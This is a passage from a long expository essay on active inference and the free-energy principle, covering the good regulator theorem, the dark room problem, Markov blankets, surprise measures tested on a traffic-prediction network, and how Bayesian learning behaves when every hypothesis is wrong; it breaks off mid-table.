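z = ψ(r,s)

A good regulator makes the outcomes as uniform as possible, which means that it minimises their entropy. Suppose a regulator responds to the same state sometimes with one action and sometimes with another, and the outcomes differ. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall. In an optimal regulator, then, all the actions taken in a given state lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore follows a fixed rule:

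r = h(s)

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because the rule maps the system's states onto the regulator's actions.

A gardener who heats a greenhouse on cold days and opens the vents on hot ones follows a rule of this kind, and a passer-by could tell the weather from what the gardener does. But if a wine cellar stays at 12 °C whenever its door is shut, the simplest optimal regulator keeps the door shut whatever the weather. This rule also counts as a model under the theorem, although it carries no information about the weather. The "if and only if" fails as well, because a gardener who opens the vents on cold days and heats the greenhouse on hot ones follows an equally fixed rule but regulates the greenhouse badly.

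The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond directly to the true state of the system, which an agent can't do when its observations have hidden causes. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth proved a version for a regulator that has only partial evidence and must decide what to remember before it learns which of many goals it must pursue. If the goals are varied enough, the regulator has to keep all the information in its posterior belief about the system, but with one fixed goal it can usually forget most of that information. This result supports the action-oriented view for creatures with narrow needs and counts against it for creatures whose goals often change.

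### Making the world fit the model

An agent can close the gap between its model and the world by changing either one. Earthworms alter the soil they live in, and people who cut the corner of a park wear a path that attracts more walkers. Biologists call this niche construction, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) simulates it.

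Their agent moves around a grid of 64 squares, each of which tends to appear open or closed. It knows where it is but sees only the square it is standing on. It expects to reach a goal and to avoid closed squares, and it has 16 moves in each trial. The agent counts how often it has found each square open and how often closed. The environment also keeps counts, but it adds one to a square's "open" count whenever the agent steps there, whatever the agent saw, so a square becomes more likely to appear open the more often the agent crosses it.

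The starting counts determine how quickly each side changes. If an agent starts with counts of 1/8 for open and 1/8 for closed, one open observation raises its probability of "open" from 50% to 90%. If it starts with 2 and 2, the same observation raises it only to 60%. The researchers combined fast and slow learners with rigid and malleable environments. These were the results after four trials:

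| | Rigid environment | Malleable environment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | Finds the existing open route and keeps to it | Keeps to the same route and does not discover that squares it once found closed have opened |
| Slow learner | Does not learn an open route | Keeps heading straight for the goal and wears a new path without knowing it |

The slow learner in the malleable environment illustrates the enactive view well. It persists with a poor plan until the plan becomes a good one. In longer runs of 32 trials, however, the fast learner in the rigid environment had the lowest free energy. It quickly learned what its environment was like and followed the existing route. The fast learner in the malleable environment quickly made a shortcut, but it kept changing the surroundings it was trying to predict, so it continued to expect mild surprise.

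The simulation therefore shows that action can make a world match an agent's expectations, but in this case learning about a stable world worked better. The programmers also made the environment unusually favorable to the agent, because a visit could only make a square more open, whereas people who cross a real lawn every day may turn it to mud.

### Learning only what matters

An agent still has to acquire its action-oriented model, and it may miss something important if it looks only at what serves its goals. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) tested this with a simulated bacterium looking for the source of a chemical. At each step the bacterium detects whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it is facing, and either "runs" forwards or "tumbles" into a random new direction. It expects, and so prefers, rising concentrations,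 but it has to learn how each action affects what it will detect next.

The researchers compared four methods of choosing actions during learning, with 300 models for each method and length of training. They then tested every bacterium for 1,000 steps, starting 400 units from the source. All the bacteria chose actions by the same method in this test, so any differences between the groups could only come from the learned models. The researchers measured each model's accuracy by its KL divergence from a model of the same form with unlimited training on every combination of state and action.

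| Basis for choosing actions during learning | Accuracy of the model | Success in reaching the source |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred observations only | Lowest | Little improvement with training |
| Information only | Highest | Good after longer training |
| Chance | Highest | Good after longer training |
| Preferred observations and information | Intermediate | Good after the least training |

The bacteria that combined preferences with curiosity learned mostly about running while the concentration was rising, which is what a bacterium does when approaching the source. When the researchers reversed the preference, the bacteria learned mostly about running while the concentration was falling. The same environment therefore produced different models, depending on the agent's preferences.

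Among the bacteria that pursued only their preferences, 36% made no real progress towards the source after 4,000 steps of training, and extending the training to 10,000 steps did not help. Tschantz and colleagues examined one of the failed models and found a false belief that tumbling was more likely than running to keep the concentration rising. The bacterium therefore tumbled all the time and never collected the evidence that would have corrected this belief. When the researchers gave a similar model to a bacterium that also valued information, it tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had little left to learn from tumbling. Then it tried running, found that running worked, and carried on.

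The comparison by Tschantz and colleagues supports a weaker conclusion than their claim that the agents behaved adaptively because of their models' inaccuracy and not just in spite of it. Agents with the least accurate models performed worst, and those with the most accurate models also reached the source, given more training. Inaccuracy about irrelevant matters saved time, but the error about tumbling badly hurt performance. Even the "accurate" models were narrow, because the researchers had left out the bacterium's position, its orientation and any map of the chemical. The success of such a sparse model is good evidence that control may need very little information, but the bacteria did not learn for themselves what to leave out.

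Torresan and colleagues found a similar trade-off with simulated agents crossing a grid of nine squares. All ten agents given an exact intermediate goal for every step reached the far corner in every episode from the eighth onwards, but they learned less about how their actions moved them around the grid. Agents with only a final goal made more mistakes but eventually found all six shortest routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked one of the routes.

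### When predictions are also preferences

The simulated bacterium treats rising concentrations as more probable than falling ones. This is false as a neutral forecast, at least until the bacterium makes it true by swimming towards the source. Active inference uses such predictions in place of separate desires or rewards. Pezzulo and colleagues compare them with the set point of a thermostat.

But this way of encoding preferences uses "surprising" to mean both unexpected and unwanted. Someone who has turned a shower to its hottest setting may be 90% sure that the water will scald them. Under that forecast, scalding water has a surprisal of 0.15 bits. Under a distribution that describes the showers they want, scalding water might have a probability of 0.01, which gives it a surprisal of 6.6 bits. A single number for "surprise" can't show whether the water was unexpected or unwanted.

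A simulation by Pezzulo and colleagues shows how the mixture can affect belief. A finger points straight up, and the agent has a prior preference for it to be horizontal. If the agent can move the finger, the mismatch drives it to do so until the belief, the preference and the actual angle agree. If the agent cannot move it, and the preference and the evidence have equal weight, the agent comes to believe that the finger is about halfway between vertical and horizontal. Partly believing what it would like to be true is useful to the agent as a step towards action, but it is an error when action is impossible.

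Designers can avoid this by keeping the two distributions separate. Torresan and colleagues' agents have one distribution for where a plan will probably take them and another, P\*, for where they want to be. They choose between plans by comparing the two, and they do not use P\* to estimate where they are. Similarly, a person in the shower needs both an accurate belief that the water is too hot and a standard for how hot it should be. So the fact that preferences are "false" predictions is a poor argument for inaccurate beliefs.

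### The dark room

If organisms act to minimise surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing happens in it and they could predict every sensation. The dark room problem is to explain why they don't. It applies equally to Conant and Ashby's criterion for a good regulator. By this criterion, more uniform outcomes are better, so a cellar at a constant 45 °C is as good as one at a constant 12 °C.

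Karl Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) that surprise depends on the agent's model. The uniform sensations of a dark room can be improbable for a creature that expects light, food and company. Bruineberg and colleagues give the same answer in their niche-construction paper and add that a bat might find the room normal.

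Their formula for expected free energy, G, shows how the answer works. An agent scores a plan by

G = KL(Q(o) ‖ P\*(o)) + ambiguity

Here Q(o) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe if it follows the plan, and P\*(o) describes what it prefers to observe. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. Suppose a person's P\* gives light a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1. Staying in the dark room makes darkness certain, so the first term is 3.3 bits. If the person goes out and the forecast matches P\*, the term is zero. For a bat with the opposite preferences, the term for staying is only 0.15 bits. Only the preferences favor the person's leaving, because a dark room looks the same whatever is in it and so has zero ambiguity.

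Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone restated the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They worried that the standard reply protects the theory by crediting people with whatever predictions their behaviour requires. If someone goes to a party, they must have predicted going to parties, and if they stay at home, they must have predicted a quiet evening. A theory that can account for either choice in this way doesn't explain why the person made one rather than the other.

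Two groups answered them in the same journal that year. Anil Seth, Beren Millidge and colleagues, including Tschantz and Buckley, appealed to curiosity. An agent that minimises expected free energy looks for observations that will reduce its uncertainty, so it has a reason to switch on the lamp. Suppose the occupant knows that the room contains one of four equally likely objects. Turning on the lamp would provide 2 bits of information, while sitting still would provide none. This answer doesn't depend on a preference for light, but it works only while there is something left to learn. Once the occupant has seen the object, curiosity gives them no reason to keep the lamp on, and in a room with nothing new to find they would need another motive to leave.

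Sander Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argued that organisms predict they will do well, and that experience keeps this optimism within bounds. Sun and Firestone replied that people make pessimistic predictions too. A student who feels sure of failing an exam does not usually set out to fail it. Supporters of active inference can say that the student's forecast and preference are different distributions and that the preference guides action, but then they need a way to tell which predictions are preferences.

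For some preferences, there is evidence independent of the behaviour they are used to explain. A physiologist can establish that human enzymes work best at about 37 °C without watching what anyone does on a hot day, and can then predict that people will look for shade. Nobody has a comparable measurement for a preference for novelty or company. The main evidence that people have such preferences is that they leave dark rooms, which is the behaviour the theory is meant to explain.

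## The view that the model is the scientist's description of the agent

Anyone who watches a person leave a dark room can write down a generative model in which darkness is improbable and the person acts to avoid it. The model might predict the person's behaviour very well. Instrumentalists think this is all a generative model has to do. They see it as a tool scientists use to describe an agent, and they want a further argument from anyone who says the agent itself holds the beliefs in the model. Enactive writers also doubt that the brain contains an inner picture of the world, but many of them still treat the model as something the organism has or is.

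### Why a good fit is not enough

Generative models fit many things that have no beliefs. In 2020, Manuel Baltieri and colleagues showed that a Watt governor, the spinning device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, can be described as minimising free energy. *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) gives an even simpler example, an egg in an egg-and-spoon race. A careful runner keeps the forces that reach the egg through the spoon within the narrow range that holds it in place. An analyst can give those forces a high probability and all others a low one, so the egg avoids "surprise" until it falls, even though only the runner is acting to keep it in place.

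Van Es and Kirchhoff distinguish this kind of surprise from an agent's surprise at an unexpected sensation. They also discuss the "pebble challenge", the worry that mathematics that applies equally to pebbles and organisms cannot explain what is special about organisms. They respond by adding autonomy as a further condition, but take no side on whether organisms literally contain the model.

By a theorem from statistics, roughly, if no other rule improves on a decision rule in every situation, then there is some prior under which a Bayesian would follow that rule. Finding a model that fits an agent's behavior is therefore weak evidence that the agent uses it.

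Usually, several models will fit an agent's behavior. Suppose two people take an umbrella to work every day, and carrying it causes each of them one unit of annoyance. The first thinks the chance of rain is 0.5 and would suffer 3 units from getting wet. The second thinks it is 0.1 but has a silk suit and would suffer 15. Both expect to suffer 1.5 units on average if they leave the umbrella at home, so they behave identically. To find out what they believe about rain, a researcher would need other evidence, such as the odds at which each of them would bet on it.

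### Equations and what they are about

Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, separates a scientific model's structure from its construal, the scientist's interpretation of what the structure is about. The same equations can be about chemicals or fish, depending on the construal. In 1910, Alfred Lotka published equations for chemical reactions that speed themselves up. In 1926, Vito Volterra used equations of the same form to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had flourished when the First World War interrupted fishing.

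Andrews thinks the free-energy principle is also just a structure, with no empirical content that an experiment could confirm or refute. Scientists make claims about the world only when they add a construal, and they have to test those claims against evidence, one model at a time. Mistaking part of a model for part of the world is called reification. The term "free energy" makes this mistake more likely because in Richard Feynman's statistical mechanics it referred to a real physical energy. When machine learning researchers borrowed the method in the 1990s, they kept the term for a purely statistical quantity.

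If the principle is empty, as this defence holds, it cannot explain how organisms stay alive, although some of its supporters claim it does. But Andrews leaves open whether a particular model built with the principle correctly describes something in a particular brain.

Thomas van Es had argued in 2020 for a stronger conclusion, that an organism's internal states are not models. As Andrews reconstructs the argument, these states only covary with the organism's surroundings, which is not enough to represent them. Scientific models either represent their targets or count as models because of scientists' shared practices, and an organism's states meet neither condition. Andrews considers instrumentalism reasonable but rejects this argument for it. Many philosophers deny that scientific models must represent anything, and a generative model is only a joint probability distribution, which need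 not meet the same conditions as a scientific model.

The second objection seems decisive against the claim that organisms cannot have generative models, but it doesn't show that they have them. Pisano gives a different argument for instrumentalism in *An instrumentalist take on the models of the Free-Energy Principle*. He argues that these models are meant to share their targets' structure exactly, and then applies the standard criticisms of theories that explain representation by such shared structure.

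### Markov blankets

Supporters of the free-energy principle describe the boundary between a system and its surroundings as a Markov blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for a more modest concept.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) use a burglar alarm to explain Pearl's idea. A burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause movement in the house, and that movement or a power surge may set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone if they hear it. John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent.

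The Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes everything else in the model useless for predicting it. For John's call, the blanket consists of the alarm and his tinnitus:

P(call | alarm, tinnitus, burglar) = P(call | alarm, tinnitus)

In a network of this kind, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of "movement" therefore contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge matters because it could also explain the alarm, so if the alarm rang during a surge, movement becomes less likely. Statisticians use blankets to save work, since they can update each variable while ignoring everything outside its blanket.

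Karl Friston used the idea differently in a 2013 paper, *Life as we know it*. He simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that affected each other at short range, and tabulated which particles influenced which. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside of a system and used Pearl's rule to find their blanket. He divided the blanket into sensory states, which outside particles influence directly, and active states, which make up the rest. On a plot of the soup, the blanket surrounded the inner particles like a cell membrane.

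Bruineberg and colleagues point out that much of this result depended on the modeller. Friston chose the number of inner particles and counted electrochemical influences but not Newtonian ones. The forces were also short-range, so it is unsurprising that a particle's closest influences lie around it. Later writers nevertheless treated Markov blankets as the real boundaries of cells, minds and even societies. Bruineberg and colleagues call these supposed boundaries "Friston blankets", to distinguish them from the "Pearl blankets" that exist only inside a statistical model.

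Their best example against the newer use is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer makes neurons in the patient's spine fire, and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can make the same neurons fire. In a simple network, the hammer and the command are both direct causes of the firing, so the hammer belongs to the command's blanket, even though the blanket is supposed to mark the edge of the patient.

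A modeller could fix this by adding the nerve signal that runs from the stretched muscle to the spine. The signal would then replace the hammer in the blanket. But the boundary would have moved because the model became more detailed, even though the patient had not changed. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants blankets to mark real boundaries must first justify using one model rather than another, and that the mathematics cannot provide this justification.

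### How defenders reply

The 35 commentaries printed with the article show that supporters of the free-energy principle disagree about what it commits them to. Thomas Parr, Friston and Maxwell Ramstead replied that there is only one kind of Markov blanket, which people use in different settings. Bruineberg and colleagues answered by citing Friston's own work. In many random processes, the present separates the past from the future, as a Pearl blanket would, but Friston and his co-authors had written that these present states are not the blankets they had in mind. Their blankets also require a particular pattern of influence between a system and its surroundings. This answer is convincing, because justifying the simpler concept does not justify the extra assumptions that the other one needs.

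Other defenders call the charge of reification itself a fallacy, as Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) do in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*. They present their paper as a theory of how people use the principle to model physical systems. But instrumentalists can accept the principle if that is what it is for.

Realists have a better reply in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, which denies that discrepancies between map and territory imply instrumentalism. Contour lines exist only on the map, but the slope they record is real. Julian Kiverstein and Michael Kirchhoff made a similar point in their commentary: a blanket in a model could pick out a real boundary without itself existing in the world. Kiefer and Hohwy also defended realism, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. These replies show that a realist need not believe anything absurd, but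 realists must still explain which features of an organism correspond to which parts of the model. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, prefer a continuum between the instrumentalist and realist readings, and Bruineberg and colleagues were sympathetic to this.

Some researchers want to settle such questions by experiment. Daniel Yon and Philip Corlett suggested in their commentary that people may represent their own Markov blanket, as a boundary between what they can and cannot control. If so, we would expect people who are unsure whether they control something to try actions and see what happens. Yon and Corlett stressed that a scientist can use Markov blankets to model a creature even if the creature doesn't represent one itself.

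Brain recordings can add to the evidence from behaviour. Parr and colleagues wrote down several generative models that people might use when they move their eyes around a scene. Each model predicted both brain activity and eye movements, so the researchers could compare the models on both, with a penalty for complexity. This kind of evidence can only favour one of the models the scientists thought of.

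### A neural network in place of a driver

The difference between an agent's model and a scientist's matters to engineers who want to know what will surprise a driver. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues describe a generative model as "the brain's internal representation of the world", but the one in their study is a neural network. All three work for Waymo, which has filed patents that may cover the paper's ideas.

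The network learned from real traffic, using information about lanes, stop lines, traffic lights and the vehicles' earlier movements. It produces a probability distribution over a vehicle's position at each moment in the near future, with separate peaks for different routes it might take. The researchers took the cut-in and the sudden stop from recordings by Waymo's cars. The vehicle that stopped was turning right, with another vehicle behind it.

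The researchers calculated four measures of surprise for each event. Surprisal and a new measure, Residual Information, compare a vehicle's position with the network's forecast from *h* seconds earlier. Bayesian surprise and another new measure, Antithesis, compare two forecasts of the same moment, *z* seconds into the future. The forecast made *h* seconds ago is the prior, and the current one is the posterior. If *h* is 2 seconds and *z* is 0.2, the calculation for second 5 compares the forecasts of second 5.2 that the network made at seconds 3 and 5.

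Comparing forecasts can reveal a manoeuvre sooner. A fast car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared is only 16 centimetres behind its expected position after a fifth of a second. A new forecast made at that point can already show that, if the car keeps braking, it will be almost 6 metres behind one second later.

**Residual Information** addresses two faults in surprisal. Besides being above zero for the most likely outcome, surprisal requires the analyst to divide the road into bins, because an exact position has zero probability under a continuous forecast, and the result depends on the size of the bins. The new measure compares the actual position, x, with the most likely one:

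Residual Information = log [max P(x′) / P(x)]

It is zero for the most likely position, and the bin size cancels out as the bins become small. The table gives an invented example in which the forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre. The table includes Macedo and colleagues' best-fitting formula, whose value shrinks towards zero at every position as the bins get smaller.

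| | 10 cm bins | 1 cm bins |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal at the most likely position | 3.6 bits | 7.0 bits |
| Surprisal one metre away | 6.5 bits | 9.9 bits |
| Macedo and colleagues' formula, one metre away | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Residual Information, one metre away | 2.9 bits | 2.9 bits |

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues call Residual Information "parameterless", but it depends on what the analyst chooses to measure. A forecast of the distance between two cars and the equivalent forecast of the time until they collide can give different values of Residual Information for the same event.

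**Antithesis** addresses a fault in Bayesian surprise, which rises whenever a forecast changes, even if the change only confirms something expected. Suppose a car on a motorway has its indicator on. The driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch it off. Either outcome would change the forecast a good deal without surprising anyone. Antithesis uses the same formula as Bayesian surprise but adds up only some of the positions:

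Antithesis = ∫ P(x|y) log [P(x|y) / P(x)] dx

Here P(x) is the older forecast and P(x|y) is the newer one, which takes account of new information, y. The integral covers only positions that meet two conditions. The position must have been less expected than average, so that log P(x) is below its mean under the older forecast, and it must have become more likely since. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the car can do only three things:

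| | Older forecast | After it starts to change lanes | After it starts to brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Change lanes | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Brake hard | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Bayesian surprise | | 0.85 bits | 4.61 bits |
| Antithesis | | 0 | 4.94 bits |

Antithesis is therefore designed to leave out some real learning. It would be zero for the agent who was evenly split between two biases of a coin, whichever way the coin landed. This brings it close to the view that surprise requires a conflict with an expectation.

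In the two traffic events, Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise, as the researchers had intended, and surprisal stayed above zero during ordinary driving. A longer *h* made the peaks of Antithesis start earlier. A *z* of 0.2 seconds gave the highest peak for the cut-in but the lowest for the sudden stop. Engineers who only want to detect odd manoeuvres can tune these settings for that purpose. But anyone who claims that the settings describe drivers needs human evidence for each one, because nobody knows how old a driver's working forecast is.

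### The driver, the network and the traffic

It is easy to confuse the traffic, the network and the driver's model. The traffic is the generative process, which includes the intentions of the person who cuts in. The network is the analyst's model of that process. The driver who has to brake also has a model, and only that model determines whether the driver is surprised. A peak in the study's graphs shows that the network assigned a low probability to a manoeuvre.

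The network and the driver may each have information the other lacks. The network's input comes from a Waymo car's sensors, which may detect a vehicle that a lorry hides from the driver. A driver who passes the same bakery every morning may know that its van always pulls out without warning, while the network treats it like any other van. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would also need a filter for relevance, because a sudden stop on a parallel road is improbable but irrelevant to the driver.

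For some purposes, the network doesn't need to match human drivers. An analyst searching thousands of hours of recordings for unusual manoeuvres needs only a good model of traffic, and an instrumentalist could readily use the network for that. But the researchers also propose using surprise to model how quickly people respond and to judge whether self-driving cars behave predictably. If the network's predictions differ from what human drivers expect, a car could score well for predictability and still startle the people around it.

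The 2023 study could not test for such differences. It demonstrated the measures on two events that the researchers had chosen because they looked surprising, and it did not compare the results with drivers' ratings or response times. In 2022, Johan Engström, who co-wrote the study, and other colleagues had proposed a way to make the comparison with response times. Real traffic often has no clear moment at which to start timing a response, so they suggested starting when surprising evidence first appears and treating the response as the result of a gradual build-up of that evidence. Other researchers have since used models based on this idea in tests of how well automated cars avoid collisions.

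To show that the network matches drivers, researchers could pause recordings and ask people where each vehicle will be in two seconds, then compare the spread of their answers with the network's forecast. They could also check, across many events, whether peaks in surprise, as calculated from the network's forecasts, are a better predictor of when drivers brake than simpler measures such as the time left before a collision.

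Agreement between the driver and the network in ordinary traffic would prove little, because both have learned from such traffic and would tend to agree anyway. Cases where a driver's expectations are wrong or out of date are more informative. A British visitor on their first day of driving in Phoenix, for example, may be surprised by a car coming from the left, where the network gives it a high probability. A model of the visitor's beliefs would have to predict that surprise, even though this would make it a worse model of the traffic.

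## Does reducing surprise make the model truer?

If the British visitor stays in Phoenix for a month, cars coming from the left will stop being surprising, and the visitor's model of the traffic will have improved. But surprise can also fall while the model stays just as wrong, so an agent can't conclude from falling surprise alone that its model is getting closer to the world.

### What average surprisal is made of

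Write R(o) for the real probability with which the generative process produces an observation, and P(o) for the probability that the agent's model gives it. In the long run, the agent's average surprisal is

Σ R(o) [−log P(o)]

Adding and subtracting log R(o) inside the brackets splits this into two sums:

Σ R(o) [−log R(o)] + Σ R(o) log [R(o) / P(o)]

The first sum is the entropy of the process, which is the average surprisal of an observer who knows the real probabilities. The second is the KL divergence between the process and the model. So

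average surprisal = entropy of process + KL(process ‖ model)

When observations depend on earlier ones, the same identity holds with every probability conditional on what came before.

If the agent only approximates its posterior, its average free energy includes a third term, the inference gap between its recognition density and the exact posterior.

| Term | What can lower it |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the process | Acting so that observations become more predictable |
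| KL(process ‖ model) | Learning, or acting so as to get observations the model already predicts well |
| Inference gap | Better inference, or learning a model whose posterior is easier to approximate |

Better inference doesn't change the model, and neither does action, at least directly. Someone who shuts their eyes has fewer surprises but knows no more than before. Only learning changes the model, and it can make the model less accurate. Switching to a slightly worse model whose posterior is much easier to approximate raises the KL divergence between the world and the model, but can still lower free energy overall.

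Some accounts treat the model's parameters as additional hidden causes, which makes learning a kind of inference. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* does this, so it treats surprisal as constant during perception and learning, when the observations are fixed, and as changeable only through action. This is compatible with the view that learning reduces surprisal, because learning can lower the surprisal of future data even though it cannot change the surprisal of data the agent already has.

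The main difficulty is that the agent can observe only its surprisal. It cannot split its average surprisal into entropy and KL divergence because it does not know the true distribution, R.

### The lamp that costs a bit per flash

The lamp from the first section alternates strictly between red and blue, but the agent watching it assumes the flashes are independent draws with an unknown frequency of red, θ. After n flashes, r of them red, the agent assigns probability (r + 1)/(n + 2) to the next flash being red. This probability soon gets very close to 0.5 and stays there, so the agent's surprise remains about 1 bit per flash, however long it watches.

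Compare an agent whose model has one step of memory. It has one unknown probability of red after a red flash and another after a blue flash, and at the start it favours no value of either. Their total surprisals are:

| | First 100 flashes | First 1,000 flashes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 103 bits | 1,005 bits |
| One step of memory | 12 bits | 19 bits |

By the hundred-and-first flash, the agent with memory is paying about 0.03 bits a time.

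Once someone knows which colour came first, the lamp has no entropy. The first agent's surprise of 1 bit per flash is therefore all KL divergence, which a better model could remove. If somebody chose each colour by tossing a fair coin, the agent's surprise would still be 1 bit per flash, but all of it would be entropy, and no model could reduce it.

The agent cannot tell from either of the two main measures of surprise that anything is wrong. Its Bayesian surprise soon falls almost to zero, in either direction of the KL divergence. Its surprisal is high, but no higher than it expects, because an agent that gives each colour a probability of 0.5 expects a surprisal of 1 bit.

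Fitting the frequency guarantees this agreement between expected and actual average surprisal. Suppose a lamp shows red a fraction f of the time, in any order. An agent that is free to adjust θ, its probability of red, will bring it to f. Its expected surprisal per flash will then be −f log f − (1 − f) log(1 − f), which exactly equals its actual average.

### The coin that neither hypothesis fits

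A second agent watches a fair coin but assumes the chance of heads is either 0.75 or 0.25, and initially considers the two equally probable. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three. If 100 tosses produce 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, and the agent is almost certain that the chance of heads is 0.75, when it is actually 0.5. A fair coin produces a split at least this uneven, in either direction, in about 37% of runs of 100 tosses.

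This time the agent could notice from its surprisal that its model may be wrong. Under the 0.75 hypothesis, a head has a surprisal of 0.415 bits and a tail has 2, so the agent expects an average of 0.81 bits per toss. Because the coin is fair, the average from now on will be 1.21 bits, of which 1 bit is entropy and 0.21 is KL divergence. The agent cannot separate the two, but it can see that the average is higher than it expected. It could even have noticed a discrepancy in the 100 tosses it already has, because their total surprisal is 113 bits and the favoured hypothesis predicts about 81, give or take 7.

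Bayes' theorem only divides the agent's belief among the hypotheses the agent started with, however badly they all perform, so it does not make this comparison.

### Where learning leads when every hypothesis is wrong

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for what happens in such cases. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses, and the KL divergences of the process from them are K₁ and K₂ bits per observation. By the law of large numbers, after a large number n of observations the odds in favour of the first are roughly

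prior odds × 2^[n (K₂ − K₁)]

If K₁ is even slightly smaller than K₂, the exponent grows with n and the agent becomes certain of the first hypothesis. If the coin came up heads 55% of the time, the agent would settle permanently on 0.75, which is wrong but closer to the true rate than 0.25. With the fair coin, both divergences are 0.21 bits, so the exponent is zero on average and the odds depend on chance variation in the tosses. The lead of heads over tails wanders, typically reaching about 10 after 100 tosses and about 100 after 10,000. The agent therefore becomes more and more certain of one hypothesis, then switches to the other, and keeps alternating indefinitely.

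The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), which showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but if the model is incorrect it may contain several values, and the posterior need not converge to a fixed distribution over them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this to far more flexible models. Given a random sample from a single distribution, the posterior concentrates near the points in the support of the prior that have the smallest KL divergence from that distribution.

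So learning does move a model towards the process, in the sense that it finds the best forecaster the agent's assumptions allow. But that forecaster may still be far from the process, as the lamp agent shows. The agent finds the best available value of θ, which is 0.5, and its model is still 1 bit per flash away from the truth. (The lamp agent's data are not a random sample, but the direct calculation gives the same kind of answer.)

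### When the truth is among the hypotheses

Suppose the lamp agent had also given a prior probability of one in a thousand to the true pattern, strict alternation starting with either colour. Its probability for any sequence of flashes would then be at least a thousandth of the probability under alternation, so its total surprisal could never exceed that hypothesis's total by more than log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Alternation would become more probable than independent draws after ten flashes, and after twenty the odds in its favour would be about 1,900 to 1.

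David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Suppose an agent and an expert watch the same endless stream of data, and the agent gives zero probability only to events that the expert also gives zero probability. Then the expert can be certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that as the data accumulate, their probabilities for any future event, even one about the whole infinite future, will become arbitrarily close. If the expert's probabilities are those of the generative process, the agent ends up forecasting as well as someone who knows that process.

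If the condition on zero probabilities fails, two people's forecasts can stay apart however much evidence they share. *understanding the merging of opinions with increasing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Ann, who is certain that a coin has a 2/3 chance of heads, and Bob, who is certain that it is fair. Each assigns zero probability to the long-run frequency that the other is sure of, and their forecasts never get any closer.

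The condition is also stricter than it looks. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic who starts with a 0.11 probability of heads and an optimist who starts with 0.89. Both spread their belief smoothly over every possible bias, and the coin's real chance of heads is 0.65. Neither has ruled out 0.65 in the everyday sense, but a smooth distribution gives any single exact value a probability of zero, so the theorem does not apply. The two observers still agree eventually, but QuantEcon uses a different theorem to show this. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, while their forecasts for the whole future are still 0.23 apart on a scale from 0 (complete agreement) to 1.

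Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proves a version of the theorem in which either two forecasters' predictions converge or at least one forecaster is discredited. Ann and Bob fall into the second case, because no coin can have both of their frequencies. But convergence does not guarantee truth. Two people who watch the lamp with different priors over θ, both assuming independent draws, will soon agree almost perfectly that the next flash is a toss-up.

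### The same observations from different causes

An agent whose forecasts are perfect may still be wrong about what produces its observations. A reader's comment on *understanding the merging of opinions with increasing* describes Charlie, who repeatedly tosses a coin and reports the results to Alice and Bob. They consider three hypotheses: the coin is fair, the coin always lands heads, or the coin is fair but Charlie mentions only the heads. Alice starts with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and Bob with 40%, 20% and 40%. Charlie then reports only heads. Both give up the first hypothesis, but Alice ends with 67% on the coin that always lands heads and Bob with 33%, and further reports of heads won't change that.

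The commenter offers this as a case that breaks the theorem's conditions. If the hypotheses are only about reports, I would say that Alice's and Bob's forecasts do merge, since both become certain that the next report will be heads. They still disagree about what causes the reports, which the theorem does not cover. One of them could settle this by handing Charlie a coin with tails on both sides. Charlie will start reporting tails if the old coin was responsible for all those heads, and will report nothing if Charlie was leaving the tails out.

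The direction of a cause can be just as hard to observe. Suppose a resident notices that on 30% of evenings the neighbour's dog barks and the porch light comes on, on 10% there is only barking, on 10% there is only the light, and on the rest there is neither. Perhaps the neighbour hears the dog and switches on the light. Perhaps the light wakes the dog. The rules of probability allow either order:

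P(bark) P(light | bark) = P(light) P(bark | light)

Here both sides equal 0.4 × 0.75. The two models agree on the probability of every possible evening, so their surprisal will always be the same. Both also have zero KL divergence from the process.

The models make different predictions if the resident decides when to turn on the light, because the light then no longer depends on whether the dog has barked.

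| | Barking causes the light | The light causes barking |
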